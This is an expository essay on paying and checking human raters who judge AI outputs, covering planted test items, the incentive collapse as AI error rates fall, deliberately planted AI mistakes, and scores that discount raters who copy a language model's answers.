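A company can plant items whose answers it already knows instead of buying a check after the rating. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that these items should have answers that are certain and should look like the other items. If the answer is debatable, a wrong response doesn't show carelessness, and if raters can recognise the planted items, they can be careful only on those. The paper recommends using between a few dozen and a hundred of them, because a small set leaves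 the system open to manipulation.

Liu and colleagues find suitable items by selecting the comparisons on which a reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's predictions matched the recorded preferences more than 90% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where its confidence was highest.

An experiment tested the approach on 90 people recruited through the research platform Prolific. Participants chose the safer of two AI answers for each of nine prompts and earned a bonus worth half their base payment only if they got both test items right. For 45 participants, the test items looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two items with an added sentence telling them which answer to choose.

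| Type of test item | Accuracy on the other seven items, if both tests right | Accuracy on the other seven items, if at least one test wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised items separated good raters from bad ones by 11.1 percentage points instead of 7. Each person had only seven other items, so even the larger gap amounts to less than one answer. The experiment shows that disguised items help identify careful raters, but because everyone could earn the bonus, it can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. The other seven items had fairly clear answers, so the results may not hold for difficult ones.

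### When the AI is nearly always right

Rewarding accuracy works less well as AI improves. Suppose each output arrives with an AI's verdict, which the rater can accept or overrule. Checking the verdict costs her 50 cents' worth of time and catches 60% of the AI's mistakes, and she never overrules a correct verdict. If the company pays her for each correct answer, checking raises her expected pay only when the AI is wrong. The payment that makes checking worthwhile is therefore $0.50 divided by 0.6 times the AI's error rate:

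| Share of AI verdicts that are wrong | Payment needed per correct answer |
|---|---|
| 20% | $4.17 |
| 5% | $16.67 |
| 1% | $83.33 |
| 0.1% | $833.33 |

The same problem arises without an AI assistant if nearly all the outputs are correct, since a rater can write "fine" on everything and almost always be right.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human–AI contracting paradox. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Knowledge at Wharton's summary of their research, says that a company may rationally delay adopting a better AI, accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. It recommends AI that is predictably weak at certain tasks, so that people know where to look for errors.

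Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that changing the payment formula can't solve the problem if the payment is never negative, rises with accuracy and depends only on which of the rater's final answers are right. As the AI's error rate approaches zero, the payment needed to sustain any given level of effort grows without limit. The result covers payments based on random checks and bonuses for high overall accuracy.

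Their remedy is for the company to deliberately show the rater a wrong AI verdict on a small share of tasks and pay her a bonus if she corrects it. A rater who copies every verdict never receives the bonus. In the example above, if 5% of verdicts are planted mistakes, checking is worthwhile once the bonus reaches $0.50/(0.05 × 0.6) = $16.67. A rater who checks earns it on 3% of outputs, so it costs the company an average of 50 cents per output, whether the AI's natural error rate is 20% or 0.1%.

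The planted mistakes have to be hard to spot without doing the work. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's answers or reusing its past mistakes that people have corrected. Past mistakes look more natural, but the company may not have enough of them.

One version of the method also chose which items to label. In simulations based on a survey and on protein data, it cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% and 70%, respectively. But the simulated raters responded to pay exactly as assumed in the model, and the company knew how their effort affected their accuracy, so the savings don't show how real raters would behave.

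Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested a related payment on 180 people. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, and for each one they could accept an AI's suggestion or solve it themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had solved the image themselves. The third also earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had solved the image themselves and the AI was unsure about it.

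| Payment | Accepted the AI's suggestion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Bonus where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% |

The bonuses clearly changed how often people accepted the AI's suggestions. The researchers report the small differences in accuracy as statistically significant, but luck could easily produce a one-percentage-point difference between groups of 60 people who each classified about 25 images. Some of the change in acceptance was also only apparent, because people who could earn a bonus on every image often chose to "solve" one and then submitted the AI's answer anyway. A company should therefore pay people for finding mistakes, as Yin and colleagues propose, and not for claiming to have worked independently.

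### When raters submit a model's answers

A company can catch raters who copy its suggestions by planting mistakes in them, but a rater may instead paste the output into her own chatbot and submit its verdict. Test items may not catch her either. If the company chose items that a reward model was confident about, her chatbot will probably get them right too. Peer payments may even reward her, because raters who use the same chatbot will agree.

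In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a score that discounts agreement raters could get by copying a language model. The company first gets its own answers from a model. It then scores raters as in the multi-task payment, but compares only outputs to which the model gave the same answer. If two raters copy exactly those answers, they match as often on different outputs as on the same one and score zero. Two raters score well if they both notice a flaw that the model missed.

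They tested the score on two sets of human ratings, one of offensive comments and one of preferences between AI answers, by replacing some raters with simulated cheats. Some cheats submitted answers from GPT-4, some answered at random and some nearly always gave the most common answer. On the preference data, the score ranked a genuine rater above a cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the best alternative measures. It was also more reliable, reaching at least 77% in nine out of ten simulated crowds, while none of the others reached more than 45% that often. On the offensive comments, the improvement was only one or two percentage points.

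The method works best if the company uses the same model as the cheats. Suppose a model judges 95% of outputs correctly in the running example. Once the company discounts that model's answers, honest raters average about 2 cents per output instead of 8. A rater who copies a different model that is just as accurate, but makes different mistakes, averages nearly 4 cents when her peers are honest. She earns more than an honest rater because her answers are more accurate and the discount doesn't cover them. Zhang and colleagues found that people's answers had more in common with one another than with a model's when the company and the cheat used the same model, but not always when they used different ones. The study used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three small open models, so the company would have to repeat the test with the models its raters can use now.

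The score also can't reward a careful rater for finding what the company's model already found. If the model were always right, honest raters would score zero too. This is reasonable if the company wants only information it couldn't get from a model, but it gives an honest rater little reason to look unless she expects to find something the model missed.

### Outputs that nobody can check

There may be no trusted judge for the hardest outputs, but this is a problem only if the rater can tell. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone could judge an output, a 5% checking rate is effectively 2.5% for her, and the $400 prize has to double to give her the same incentive. No prize is large enough if she is sure that nobody could judge it.

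Some outputs can be checked, but only at high cost. A company might pay a panel of specialists $2,000 to settle one difficult output in every 200, which would add an average of $10 to the cost of each output. To give raters the same incentive as a $20 prize on every output, the company would have to offer a $4,000 prize on the one it checks.

By planting mistakes, the company can check raters on some outputs that it can't judge as a whole. For example, it can change the dosage in a medical answer and know that the new figure is wrong without knowing whether the rest of the answer is right. But this rewards raters only for finding the kinds of flaws that the company thinks to insert. If raters learn that planted flaws are usually altered numbers, they may check the numbers and skip the reasoning.

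Checks on easy outputs may not make raters careful with hard ones. In an experiment by Holstein and colleagues, participants could see which images carried a bonus. They accepted the AI's suggestion on 10.1% of those images and 45.2% of the others, and accuracy on images without a bonus did not improve significantly. Effort is more likely to carry over if raters can't tell which outputs the company can check, but they can often recognise the hardest outputs from their subject alone.

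Even if raters are as careful with the kinds of errors the company doesn't check as with those it does, they may not be as skilled at catching them. A rater who opens every source will catch an invented citation, but she may still approve a wrong dosage because she has no medical training. If the company checks only citations, her record will be perfect, and the company can't use it to estimate how many wrong dosages she has approved.
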